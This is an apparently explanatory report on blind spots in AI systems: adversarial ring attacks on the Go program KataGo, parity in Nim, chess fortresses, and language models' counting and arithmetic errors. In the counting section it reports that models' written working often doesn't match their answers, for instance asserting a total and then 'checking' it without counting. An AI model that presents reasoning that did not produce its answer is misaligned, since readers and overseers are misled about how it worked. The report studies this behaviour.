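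Some findings fit this explanation less well. KataGo also seems to misjudge certain rings with one stone missing. Partway through training, before it settled on attacking rings, the adversary was beating a version of KataGo that played without search by attacking large groups with few liberties. Most of these groups were not rings. This earlier attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. That suggests that KataGo's network is unreliable at judging the liberties of large groups in general, and that rings are the case in which search can't correct the error.

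### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested three possible remedies. The summary below condenses their table of results. The compute given for each attack includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

| Program under attack | Its visits per move | Attack | Attack's win rate | Attack's compute as share of program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
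| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | Newly trained ring | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | Ninth-round ring | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | Ninth-round ring | 42% | 26% |
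| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings already on the board, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months KataGo's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically. By May 2023 the original adversary, which had won 97% of its games, lost all 400 games against a new version of KataGo that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

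Further training made KataGo much better at resisting known attacks, but a retrained attack still beat it. Tseng and colleagues trained two attacks on KataGo's December 2023 network. One used a ring of stones, and the other, the "gift" attack, led KataGo to give away two stones when the rule against repeating a board position stopped it from recapturing. Wu added examples of both to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits (search steps per move), and the gift attack's had fallen from 91% to zero at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older ring adversary for 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), less than 1% of the computation used to train the May network. It won 75% of games against that network at 4,096 visits by using a bigger, more elongated ring.

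The second remedy alternately trained a defender and an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Each defender learned to beat all the earlier adversaries when it used some search. But the ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the ninth defender at 4,096 visits.

Every adversary in the series used a ring, but the rings varied in size, position, and especially the shape of the stones inside. To a human, these differences are subtle and barely affect how hard it is to defend.

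The defence gave some protection. An adversary trained from an earlier starting point won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the defence also made the program weaker in ordinary play. The original KataGo won 66% of its games against this defender when both used 4,096 visits, a difference of about 115 rating points. Somebody who compared ratings alone would therefore have preferred the original, even though it was worse at judging circular groups.

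If passing information between neighbours causes the error, a network that doesn't depend on this might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which each part of the board can draw on information from any other part in a single step. The program won two of three games against professionals. Its rating is about 3877 with 32,768 visits, roughly the level of the best humans, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

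A tuned version of the ring adversary beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The table shows that the attack used a lot of compute relative to the transformer's training, but this is a little misleading, because the transformer had received very little training (563 GPU-days) and most of the attack's compute went into the original adversary. The tuning alone took about 410 GPU-days. Even the untuned adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

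This result shows that a program can misjudge circular groups without using convolution. It doesn't refute Wu's whole account, because he had said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. A transformer can also learn a shortcut that fails on circular groups, and training does little to correct it if the practice games contain hardly any such groups. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the practice games are the cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself can settle on a faulty way of judging groups that no opponent exploits. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

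### A missing concept, a gap in the data or a prepared opponent?

One interpretation is that every player has weaknesses and would lose to an opponent who had studied them for long enough. A commenter in the online discussion where Wu gave his explanation argued similarly, though others disagreed. The commenter said that if a chess player beat Magnus Carlsen with a line a computer had found during preparation, the win would belong to the player, not the computer. By that reasoning, using a program to search for KataGo's weakness is ordinary preparation.

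JBXKata005's record is poor partly because the program doesn't learn between games. It fell into the same trap 15 times, whereas a human champion who fell into it once would probably avoid it in the next game. The adversary also played about a million training games against an opponent that could not change.

But preparation normally helps a strong player beat a slightly stronger one. Even the commenter who made the comparison didn't expect Carlsen to have a flaw that a generally weak player could exploit this way. The ring adversary plays like a novice, people can easily see its trap, and the trap worked on programs the adversary had never studied.

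Tseng and colleagues propose a test in which an observer who knows everything about the game can hand any of the program's moves to a human of ordinary skill. The program is "human-robust" if there is no point at which the human would consistently and deliberately do substantially better. A chess grandmaster who loses to a brilliant new move would pass an equivalent test, because an ordinary player would do no better in the same position. All the Go programs they tested fail the Go version.

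The second reading, that KataGo lacked examples, is almost certainly part of the explanation. Adding a tiny share of ring positions to its training was enough to stop any particular attack, but it did not produce a general ability to judge rings. A person who has seen the trick once can defend against a ring of another size, in another corner, with different stones inside it. KataGo trained on ring positions for well over a year, and the nine-round defender faced thousands of deliberate attacks, yet both still lost to new variants. A much larger and more varied collection of examples might still work, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying it.

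So the failure arose from a lack of data, but it still counts as a missing concept under this report's definition, because the errors are systematic across positions whose outcome depends on one feature. I am unsure only which concept to name. To defend a ring, beginners need to know that each liberty counts once and that a group without enough liberties dies, whatever its shape. They don't need a separate concept of a ring. KataGo approximates that rule well for nearly every group that arises in normal play, but the approximation fails when a group forms a ring.

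### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's developers have since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a website that analyses Go games, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the analysis is significantly stronger at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Better average play is not evidence that the new networks judge circular groups correctly, and the vision transformer's losses are a reason not to assume they do. Tseng and colleagues also mention a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network that handled a set of positions with circular groups better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

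In July 2026 KataGo lost a match to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, by two games to one. Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, an important condition that the headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits. He lost the first game badly. He won the second by 4.5 points, becoming the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He won the third by 11.5 points in 221 moves (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수*).

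The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports these limits and describes how he won the second game. He chose the "flying dagger", a long, intricate corner opening, to settle much of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. He then protected his lead and calculated the endgame precisely.

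The flying dagger was once a known trouble spot for Go programs, so it may have helped Shin a little, although KataGo's developer had dealt with it by adding many of its variations to the training. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he used a ring, and his narrow win with a 17-point head start looks like ordinary strong play.

The match is therefore consistent with KataGo being much stronger than any human in an even game, though three games are too few to show by how much. Comparing the match with Pelrine's win also helps show how unusual the ring is. Pelrine, an amateur, beat a KataGo-based program after giving it nine handicap stones, while the best player in the world received two from KataGo and still lost one of their three games.

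## Can a program's rating rise without it learning the rule that decides the game?

In most Go positions nobody knows the best move for certain, so people judge Go programs mainly by their results. In Nim, a far simpler game, a rule that takes only a short calculation gives the correct move in every position. As a program trains, researchers can therefore measure how well it has learned the rule separately from its rating.

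### Nim and its solution

Nim begins with several heaps of counters. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player removes one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the right move, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and checks whether each column contains an odd or even number of 1s. Writing 1 under each odd column and 0 under each even one gives the nim-sum. Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

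| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Nim-sum** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the nim-sum isn't zero, the player to move can win by making it zero. Here the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, leaving 2. This changes the heap's binary digits in the three odd columns, from 1001 to 0010.

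The method works because every move changes exactly one heap, so any move from a nim-sum of zero leaves at least one column with an odd number of 1s. The other player can always restore zero by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping its digits in all the odd columns, which makes that heap smaller. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

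A player therefore needs little more than binary notation and the distinction between odd and even to play perfectly. Nim also represents a family of "impartial" games, in which both players have the same moves. By the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap.

### The rating rose and the accuracy didn't

Zhou and Riis first posted their Nim experiments in 2022 and later published them in the journal *Machine Learning*. They built a small program in the style of AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play chess, Go and shogi through self-play. The program's search used a policy network and a value network to choose a move. The program began with only the rules of Nim.

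They trained it separately on three boards. The smallest had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the next added a heap of 11, and the largest also had a heap of 13. Each new version played all the earlier ones to get an Elo rating.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Self-play rating | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | Rose quickly | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Rose more slowly | Over 60% |
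| 7 | 645,120 | Rose for about 420 rounds, then stalled | About 50% |

With seven heaps, the program kept improving against its earlier versions while its value network predicted the winner correctly only half the time. The move its policy network rated highest was correct barely more often than a random move.

Zhou and Riis think the program memorised positions that came up often in self-play. Search probably helped too, because near the end of a game it can follow the few remaining moves to the finish. A few correct moves at the end can be enough to beat an opponent that makes mistakes throughout, but a player who used the nim-sum wouldn't make those mistakes.

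The accuracy figures are less informative than they look, because most Nim positions are wins for the player to move. A position is a loss only if its nim-sum is zero. With five heaps, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the fifth heap makes it zero, whatever the first four contain. So 90% of positions are wins, and a network that always answered "win" would score 90%. On the larger boards, it would score over 90% on positions sampled uniformly, far more than the trained networks did.

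Choosing the right move is a better test, because a program can't do well by always giving the same answer. The policy network's first choice on the five-heap board was right about 40% of the time.

The program's success depended heavily on how familiar the position was. In the starting position, the policy network gave 97.9% of its probability to the winning move, taking the whole heap of 9. In the worked example above, where one heap has 5 counters instead of 7, it gave 97.4% to taking 8 counters from the heap of 9, when the winning move is to take 7. The value network correctly rated the position after taking 8 as nearly hopeless for the program, but the search still failed, trying the winning move about nine times in more than four million simulations.

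With seven heaps, the program didn't find any of the three winning opening moves, even after four million simulations. Its policy network rated all the legal moves about equally, and its value network rated every resulting position as roughly even.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Someone who sees half of a chessboard can often guess who is ahead, because the visible pieces are some evidence about the whole position. But if one digit in a random string of 0s and 1s is hidden, the others give no clue to the string's parity, which is whether it has an odd or even number of 1s. Neural networks usually learn by finding patterns that are right slightly more often than chance and then refining them, and parity has no such patterns.

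Self-play makes this worse by mislabeling some positions. The training procedure labels every position in a game according to who won. If a player was losing at move 5 but won because the opponent blundered at move 9, the position at move 5 gets the wrong label. In chess such errors tend to average out, since the player with an extra queen wins more often even when both players are poor. In Nim, averaging over similar positions doesn't help, because positions that look almost the same can have opposite correct labels. In earlier experiments, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong labels could leave a network doing no better than guessing at the parity of moderately long strings. A network that guesses misdirects the search, which then produces more bad games to learn from.

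They also ran two controlled experiments on the five-heap board. When they replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate entry for each position, the program chose the right move about 80% of the time, twice as often as before. Self-play can therefore find most of the right moves on a small board, and the difficulty is generalising from them.

The other experiment changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds. This helps confirm that the code worked, but it is weaker evidence that parity was the obstacle, because the new strategy is about as simple as a strategy can be.

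*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) proves that networks can't compute parity on arbitrarily large inputs if they have a fixed number of layers and their weights and thresholds can't grow with the size of the board. Many real networks don't meet these conditions. A network that reads digits one at a time needs to store only a single bit to compute parity, flipping it at every 1. The program in the Nim experiments used such a network, an LSTM, so it could in principle have represented the rule, but it failed to learn it.

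Riis then trained networks on a million solved examples from a 20-heap board. A network given only the current board did poorly, while one also given the previous board learned to reply correctly. If the previous board had a nim-sum of zero, the right reply depends only on what the opponent has just changed, so the network doesn't have to check the whole board. Such a network could hold a winning position for an entire game and still be unable to tell which player was winning from a single board without any history.

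### Champions and experts

In Zhou and Riis's terms, a champion only has to get the best possible result from the normal starting position, while an expert has to play correctly from any legal position.

Their example is a Nim board with one heap of 2 and, say, 100 heaps of 1. The program moves first and wins by taking the whole heap of 2. That leaves 100 single counters and no further decisions, because each player can only take one counter at a time. The opponent takes the first, so the program takes the last.

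Suppose instead that the opponent moves first and wrongly takes one of the singles. The program should then take one counter from the heap of 2, which again leaves 100 singles with the opponent to move. If the opponent starts by taking one counter from the heap of 2, only singles are left, and the program wins whichever ones the players take. So a program that has memorised two moves plays this board perfectly.

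An expert also has to handle the heap of 2 alongside any number of singles. With 57 singles, the right move is to take one counter from the heap of 2, and with 58 it is to take both. In general, the expert must know whether the number of singles is odd or even. The champion does not need this distinction, because no decisions remain after its first move. It would have the highest possible rating on this board without any concept of parity.

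The seven-heap program couldn't find a winning first move, so it was neither a champion nor an expert. Its rising rating measured only improvement over its own earlier versions. KataGo's rating was at least linked to games against human professionals through a chain of other programs.

The experiments are also limited evidence about self-play in general. The main network had a single layer of 128 units, and the program ran only 50 to 100 simulations per move in training. Zhou and Riis didn't test newer versions of AlphaZero's method, and they say they aren't trying to prove that Nim is impossible for it. Queen Mary University of London says in its announcement, *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), that the results don't diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

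### Blind spots in chess

No single rule decides every chess position, but some positions depend on counting, much as Nim does. Zhou and Riis gave one to Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. On one side of the board, whoever moves first there loses. On the other side, a few pawns can still move safely, and they act as two small Nim heaps. The player who runs out of safe pawn moves loses.

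In one position, Leela's policy network gave 50.4% of its probability to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning move. But its value network rated the winning move correctly, and the search switched to it after examining three positions. A single constructed position that the program as a whole solved almost immediately is weak evidence of a missing concept.

Leela had more trouble with a position from a real game against Stockfish. White could force checkmate in five moves, starting with a quiet rook move. Leela's policy network ranked a rook check higher, and Leela still hadn't found the mate after searching more than a million positions. A traditional chess engine would find it almost instantly, because it searches the possible moves more systematically and relies less on a network's initial ranking of them. Leela finds forced mates in other positions, so this failure seems better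 described as a gap in its search than as a missing concept.

Leela has improved a great deal since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a transformer network added more than 100 Elo points, and that versions of Leela with such networks beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The team also tested the networks on 10,000 chess puzzles with almost no search, choosing the move that led to the best-rated position. The transformer solved 97.2% and an older convolutional network 92.5%. The new network therefore misses fewer tactics, but this doesn't show whether it would find that particular mate.

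### Fortresses: wrong evaluations and correct moves

A fortress is a chess position in which the weaker side can't be dislodged, however many extra pieces the opponent has. The physicist Roger Penrose devised one in 2017 to illustrate a difference between human and artificial intelligence. White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and several pawns, but the queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns. The bishops can move freely, but only on dark squares, so White's king is safe on the light ones. White can draw by moving the king back and forth until 50 moves have passed without a capture or pawn move, which ends the game under the rules. White loses only by disturbing the wall, for example by capturing a rook with a pawn.

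A human player can quickly see that Penrose's position is a draw. Chess engines of the time counted Black's extra pieces and evaluated the position as winning for Black. Yet Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) quotes Penrose acknowledging that Fritz and Stockfish played it correctly and drew. Some programs playing Black at a low skill setting did lose, because their evaluations put them so far ahead that they avoided a draw by repetition and gave away their bishops.

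An engine can defend correctly even when its evaluation is wrong, because it only has to rank the available moves. If it rates every king move as badly losing and every pawn capture as even worse, it will correctly move the king, even though the position is actually a draw. In *Penrose Puzzle*, a 2017 TalkChess forum discussion, a programmer explained that most moves that break a fortress lose quickly, so ordinary search avoids them. In the newspaper column *CHESS#1244*, Datta reported the same for more common fortresses in which a rook holds out against a queen.

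In the forum discussion, one user stepped a modified engine forwards and backwards through a few moves, and it then rated the position as exactly equal in under two minutes. The leader of Penrose's institute had said that solving the puzzle would take more calculation than today's supercomputers could manage.

Wrong evaluations matter more before a fortress exists, when an engine can still steer toward or away from it. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela built a fortress from a lost position against Stockfish. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its advantage at seven pawns. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns for over 100 moves, which normally means a better than 99% chance of winning, but the game ended in a draw. A transformer network from the same project rated a draw as the most likely result and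 gave 92.8% of its probability to the only move that held the position.

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected 53 fortresses and variations on Penrose's puzzles. They scored each program on whether it judged the result correctly, regardless of the move it would have played. With long thinking times, Stockfish 8 got 32% right, AlphaZero 45% and Stockfish 15 57%. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with special code for detecting fortresses, got 58%. With two minutes per move, Crystal's lead over Stockfish 15 was larger, at 54% to 42%.

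Zahavy and colleagues then tested whether AlphaZero could learn to evaluate these positions. A quickly trained version at first judged about 4% of them correctly. After playing practice games from them, without being told the answers, it judged 96% correctly. When 17 random positions were held back from this training, it still judged 15 of them correctly. But when all 17 variations on one of Penrose's puzzles were held back, it got only two right. Similarly, after training on rings, KataGo did well on familiar types of position but poorly on new ones. Zahavy and colleagues nevertheless see no fundamental barrier to a computer solving these puzzles.

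Current engines evaluate fortresses better than earlier ones, but it is unclear by how much. The developers of Stockfish 18, released in 2026, report a significant improvement over earlier versions but give no figures. They measured a gain of up to 44 rating points for its successor, Stockfish 19, and announced no further change to how it handles fortresses.

Progress has been slow partly because engine developers work to raise ratings. One programmer in the TalkChess discussion argued that looking for fortresses throughout the search would take more computing time than it was worth, because fortresses rarely affect a result. H. G. Muller, another programmer, thought the check could be quick, since an engine could first look for several pieces that have no moves. If the first programmer is right, developers who select engines purely by rating will reject a version that recognises fortresses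 in favour of a faster one that doesn't.

### Winning without complete understanding

Engines can lack this knowledge and still beat every human. *PAWN* (2026) gives ratings of about 2747 for the first version of Stockfish and 3692 for Stockfish 18. The highest rating a human has reached is 2882. If the two scales were comparable, a player rated 2882 would score about one point in 107 games against Stockfish 18. This figure is rough because engines and humans mostly play in separate pools, but Stockfish 18 would certainly win a match.

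The missing knowledge has little effect on an engine's results because fortresses are rare and a human has to survive long enough to build one. Outside games, too, an AI system could fail to grasp something that most people find obvious and still do a job better than they do, or defeat them in a conflict, if its other abilities made up for it.

Whether a program's rating can rise without it learning the rule depends on how easily an opponent can bring about the cases it handles badly. Zahavy and colleagues recount how the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top chess engine of the time, in 2008. He closed the position, offered sacrifices and provoked the engine into attacking too hard. Such wins became rarer as engines improved. In Go, Pelrine could still set up the ring repeatedly against a program far stronger than him in ordinary play.

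## Why do language models that can do research mathematics still miscount and make arithmetic errors?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians checked the proof with several programs and found every step valid.

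Ten months earlier, GPT-5.2 had multiplied 127 by 82 and answered 10,314 instead of 10,414. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, usually miscounts rows of more than about 320 identical letters.

GPT-5.2 made its error when it had to answer at once, without writing out its working or using a calculator. Written working greatly reduces errors on many problems with several steps, but it doesn't help the typical model count more identical letters. A calculator or a short program can prevent both counting and arithmetic errors if the model uses one and enters the right input. For the Riemann proof, the Lean checkers would also have rejected any step that contained a wrong sum.

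### The zero-error horizon

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, searched for the smallest problems that a model gets wrong. The zero-error horizon is the largest size up to which a model answers every instance correctly. If $T_n$ is the set of all problems of size $n$ or less, and $C$ is the set of problems that the model answers correctly, then

$$\text{horizon} = \max\{n : T_n \subseteq C\}$$

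Sato measured the size of a multiplication problem by its larger factor, so GPT-5.2's first failure at size 127 means it got all 15,876 products with factors up to 126 right. The prompts asked for only the answer, and the model had no tools.

| Task | Measure of size | Horizon | Example just beyond it | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Larger factor | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
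| Parity of the number of 1s | Length of string | 4 | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Balanced brackets | Length of string | 10 | An unbalanced 11-character string | No | Yes |
| Fewest colours for a network, with linked points in different colours | Number of points | 4 | Five points with four links | 2 | 3 |

The bracket error is perhaps the strangest. A balanced string needs equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a string with an odd number of characters can never balance. Written reasoning didn't reliably fix this error. In January 2026, Sato found that GPT-5.2-Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, also often accepted an unbalanced string, though Sato gives no error rate for it.

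The multiplication error would barely lower the model's average accuracy. If 127 × 82 were the only mistake among the 16,129 products with factors from 1 to 127, accuracy would be 99.994%.

The horizon has the opposite weakness, because a single error determines it. A model that fails once at size 10 and then never again until size 100 has a horizon of 9. The horizon also depends on how the prompt is worded. Sato gave Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, the same multiplications in five wordings and got horizons from 26 to 43.

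Sato also compared horizons with ordinary accuracy for seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Accuracy on all products up to 99 × 99 | Zero-error horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55.0% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.9% | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.3% | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2% | 22 |
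| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.6% | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.6% | 42 |

The 3B model is more accurate than the 1.5B model but has a shorter horizon. The two largest models, 32B and 72B, have the same accuracy, but their horizons differ by nine. Neither result depends entirely on one prompt. The 1.5B model had a longer horizon than the 3B model in four of the five wordings, and the 72B model had a longer horizon than the 32B model in four of the five.

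The smallest model gets more than half of the products right but has a horizon of zero, because it answers that 1 × 1 is 2. The 1.5B model first fails on 1 × 21, answering 42. Anyone who understands multiplication knows that multiplying a number by 1 leaves it unchanged, so these errors cast more doubt on whether the models understand multiplication than a wrong answer to 127 × 82 does.

### How far can models count?

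Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested 205 models on a simpler task. They asked each model to count a row of identical items, usually the letter "a" separated by commas, without using tools. They started with one item and added one at a time. Many models can run with or without written reasoning, so the study contains 296 sets of results.

Their measure, counting capacity, is more forgiving than Sato's. It marks the length at which wrong answers become more common than right ones. They fit two success rates to each model's record:

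$$P(\text{correct at length } L) = \begin{cases} p_1 & \text{if } L \le \tau \\ p_2 & \text{if } L > \tau \end{cases} \qquad p_1 > \tfrac{1}{2} > p_2$$

The capacity is the value of $\tau$ that makes the record of right and wrong answers most likely, so an early mistake barely changes it. In 284 of the 296 sets of results, the model still counted correctly at some length beyond its first mistake.

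The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Some runs stopped because the model reached its output limit, but every run that reached a clear result ended with the model losing count. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth as long as the capacity, so a model that can count 300 letters goes from mostly right to mostly wrong within about 30 letters.

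Newer models aren't consistently better. The median was 27 for models released in 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026, but several recent models count less far than the ones they replaced:

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 96 |
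| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | At least 70 |

Repeated runs of one model can differ by 20 to 30%, so the smaller differences in this table may be noise, but the fall from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 is far too large to be noise. Over the same releases, the Opus models' scores rose on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, so a developer who watched only that benchmark would have missed the fall.

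Counting capacity is also only weakly correlated with scores on other benchmarks. Across models, the correlation is 0.24 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 0.31 for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. The correlation with METR's time horizon is much higher, at 0.74 after adjusting for general capability. That could mean that counting and long tasks depend on a shared ability. However, Dai and Fan found this correlation in 24 models by screening 66 benchmarks, and they couldn't show that knowing a model's capacity improves predictions of its time horizon.

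The newest models in the study include Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Developers have released stronger models since. Counting capacity has changed irregularly from one release to the next, so the newer models' general scores are a poor guide to how far they can count.

### Wrong totals and written reasoning

The wrong totals follow patterns. Many are off by five or less, others are off by exactly 50 or 100, and some are round numbers that the model repeats for rows of many different lengths. On rows longer than its capacity, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low.

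Dai and Fan tested whether Gemini 3.7 Flash was only writing the number down wrongly. They had it answer in words or with spaces between the digits, and its totals were still missing hundreds. When they asked for only the last digit of the total, it was right 233 times out of 240, at lengths up to 479. So the model still gets the units right at lengths well past those where it starts to lose a hundred. Because it reasons before answering, it may lose the hundred in its written reasoning.

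Written reasoning made little difference to most models. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model produced 224 times as much output with reasoning on. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Some models reached their output limit before they finished, so the researchers quadrupled the limit for 16 of them. This raised the median change from zero to one item.

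When a model miscounts, its answer often doesn't follow from the working it writes out. This was true of 434 of the 697 wrong attempts that Dai and Fan examined. In some, the model stated a total first and then "checked" it without counting anything. In others, it copied out the letters with a number beside each one, but lost its place in the original and stopped at a round number or kept going. In one attempt, the numbering reached 1,000 before the model wrote that it still had to count the actual string. The written working isn't a complete record of how a model arrives at its answer, and some companies release only a summary of it.

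### Where does the count go?

Dai and Fan then looked for the running total inside six open models. They used probes, which are simple models trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. At lengths the models could handle, a probe on an early layer recovered the exact count 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, while probes on the last layer did worse.

When a row was longer than a model's capacity, the early-layer reading still rose with the row's length, at 30 to 50% of its earlier rate in five models and only 6% in the sixth. The last-layer reading fell as the true count increased. Some information about the length therefore remains in the early layers but doesn't reach the answer.

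No probe could read the exact count at any layer once the model had passed its capacity, so it would be too strong to say that the model has the total and fails to report it. A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so the researchers altered the encoded count to see whether the answer changed. Altering it at the final position, just before the answer, had almost no effect, but altering it at every letter, from the middle layers onward, shifted the answer in three of the six models.

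Replacing the internal activity at the last eight to twelve letters with activity from a row of a different length gave a clearer result. The models then often carried on counting from the other row's total. One model gave exactly the total this predicts in 10 of 13 new cases, another in 9 of 20 and a third in 7 of 18. This is good evidence that these models keep a running count and store it alongside the letters, at least for short rows.

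### Memorised answers and tokens

A model might have memorized its multiplication tables without learning a general method. Sato tested this by counting how often each product appears in C4, a large collection of web text. The correlation between how common a product was and whether the model got it right was 0.27 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.04 for the largest, which suggests that larger models rely less on memory. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because when a model makes only 141 errors in 9,801 products, its accuracy can't have a correlation much above 0.2 with anything.

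The larger models' errors also look more like slips in long multiplication. In the 72B model, 90% of wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten no greater than 100, compared with 58% in the smallest model. Such answers have the right last digit, as GPT-5.2's 10,314 does. But a model can get that digit right without carrying out long multiplication, because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors. Measurements inside a network can test more directly whether it follows such a procedure, and a later section describes them for addition.

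Memorisation therefore explains the small models' errors fairly well, but it is a much weaker explanation of why a model can count 300 letters correctly and not 350.

Another common explanation is that language models don't process text letter by letter. A program first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or groups of digits. This could plausibly cause mistakes about the letters within a word, and it may have contributed to the error on 11000.

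Dai and Fan found that tokenization explains very little of how models miscount rows of separate letters. They tested 16 models on eleven versions of the task, changing the symbol or the mark between symbols. The number of tokens per item accounted for about 1% of the variation in a model's capacity across these versions. Replacing the comma with a section sign (§) cut Claude Sonnet 5's capacity from 89 to 19, although the number of tokens hardly changed.

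That drop is still evidence against the model having a general ability to count, since a person who can count 80 letters separated by commas can also count 80 separated by section signs. However, most of the variation in the experiment was between models, and their ranking stayed mostly the same from one version of the task to the next.

### Keeping track of intermediate results

A language model processes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each token. If it has to answer at once, it can do only a limited number of steps. Written reasoning removes much of this limit, because the model can write down intermediate results and read them back.

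Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, gave models a long list of equalities between variables, such as a = b and b = c, and asked whether two particular variables must be equal. The only rule needed is that if a = b and b = c, then a = c.

DeepSeek-V3.2, answering without written reasoning, was wrong about 4% of the time when the list included the equality it was asked about. The error rate was 58% when it had to combine two statements and 85% when it had to combine three. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would be wrong only 50% of the time, so 85% is not close to random, as the researchers describe it. The correct answer is yes whenever a chain of statements connects two variables, so the model must have answered no in 85% of the three-statement cases, as though two variables were equal only if the list included that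 equality.

With written reasoning, the same model's error rate stayed at around 1% even on the hardest lists of 144 variables, so it can apply the rule when it has room to write down the steps. Explaining the rule in the prompt didn't help the version without reasoning, which also suggests that the model had trouble carrying out the rule rather than lacking the concept.

These results, all from 2025 models, don't establish a limit for every model that answers immediately. Gemini 3 Flash, which the study also classed as a non-reasoning model, had a peak error rate of about 22%, against more than 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, still made errors in about 0.04% of cases with three steps and 0.78% with seven. If each step carried the same risk, the rate at seven would be only about 0.09%, so long chains seem to cause some further difficulty.

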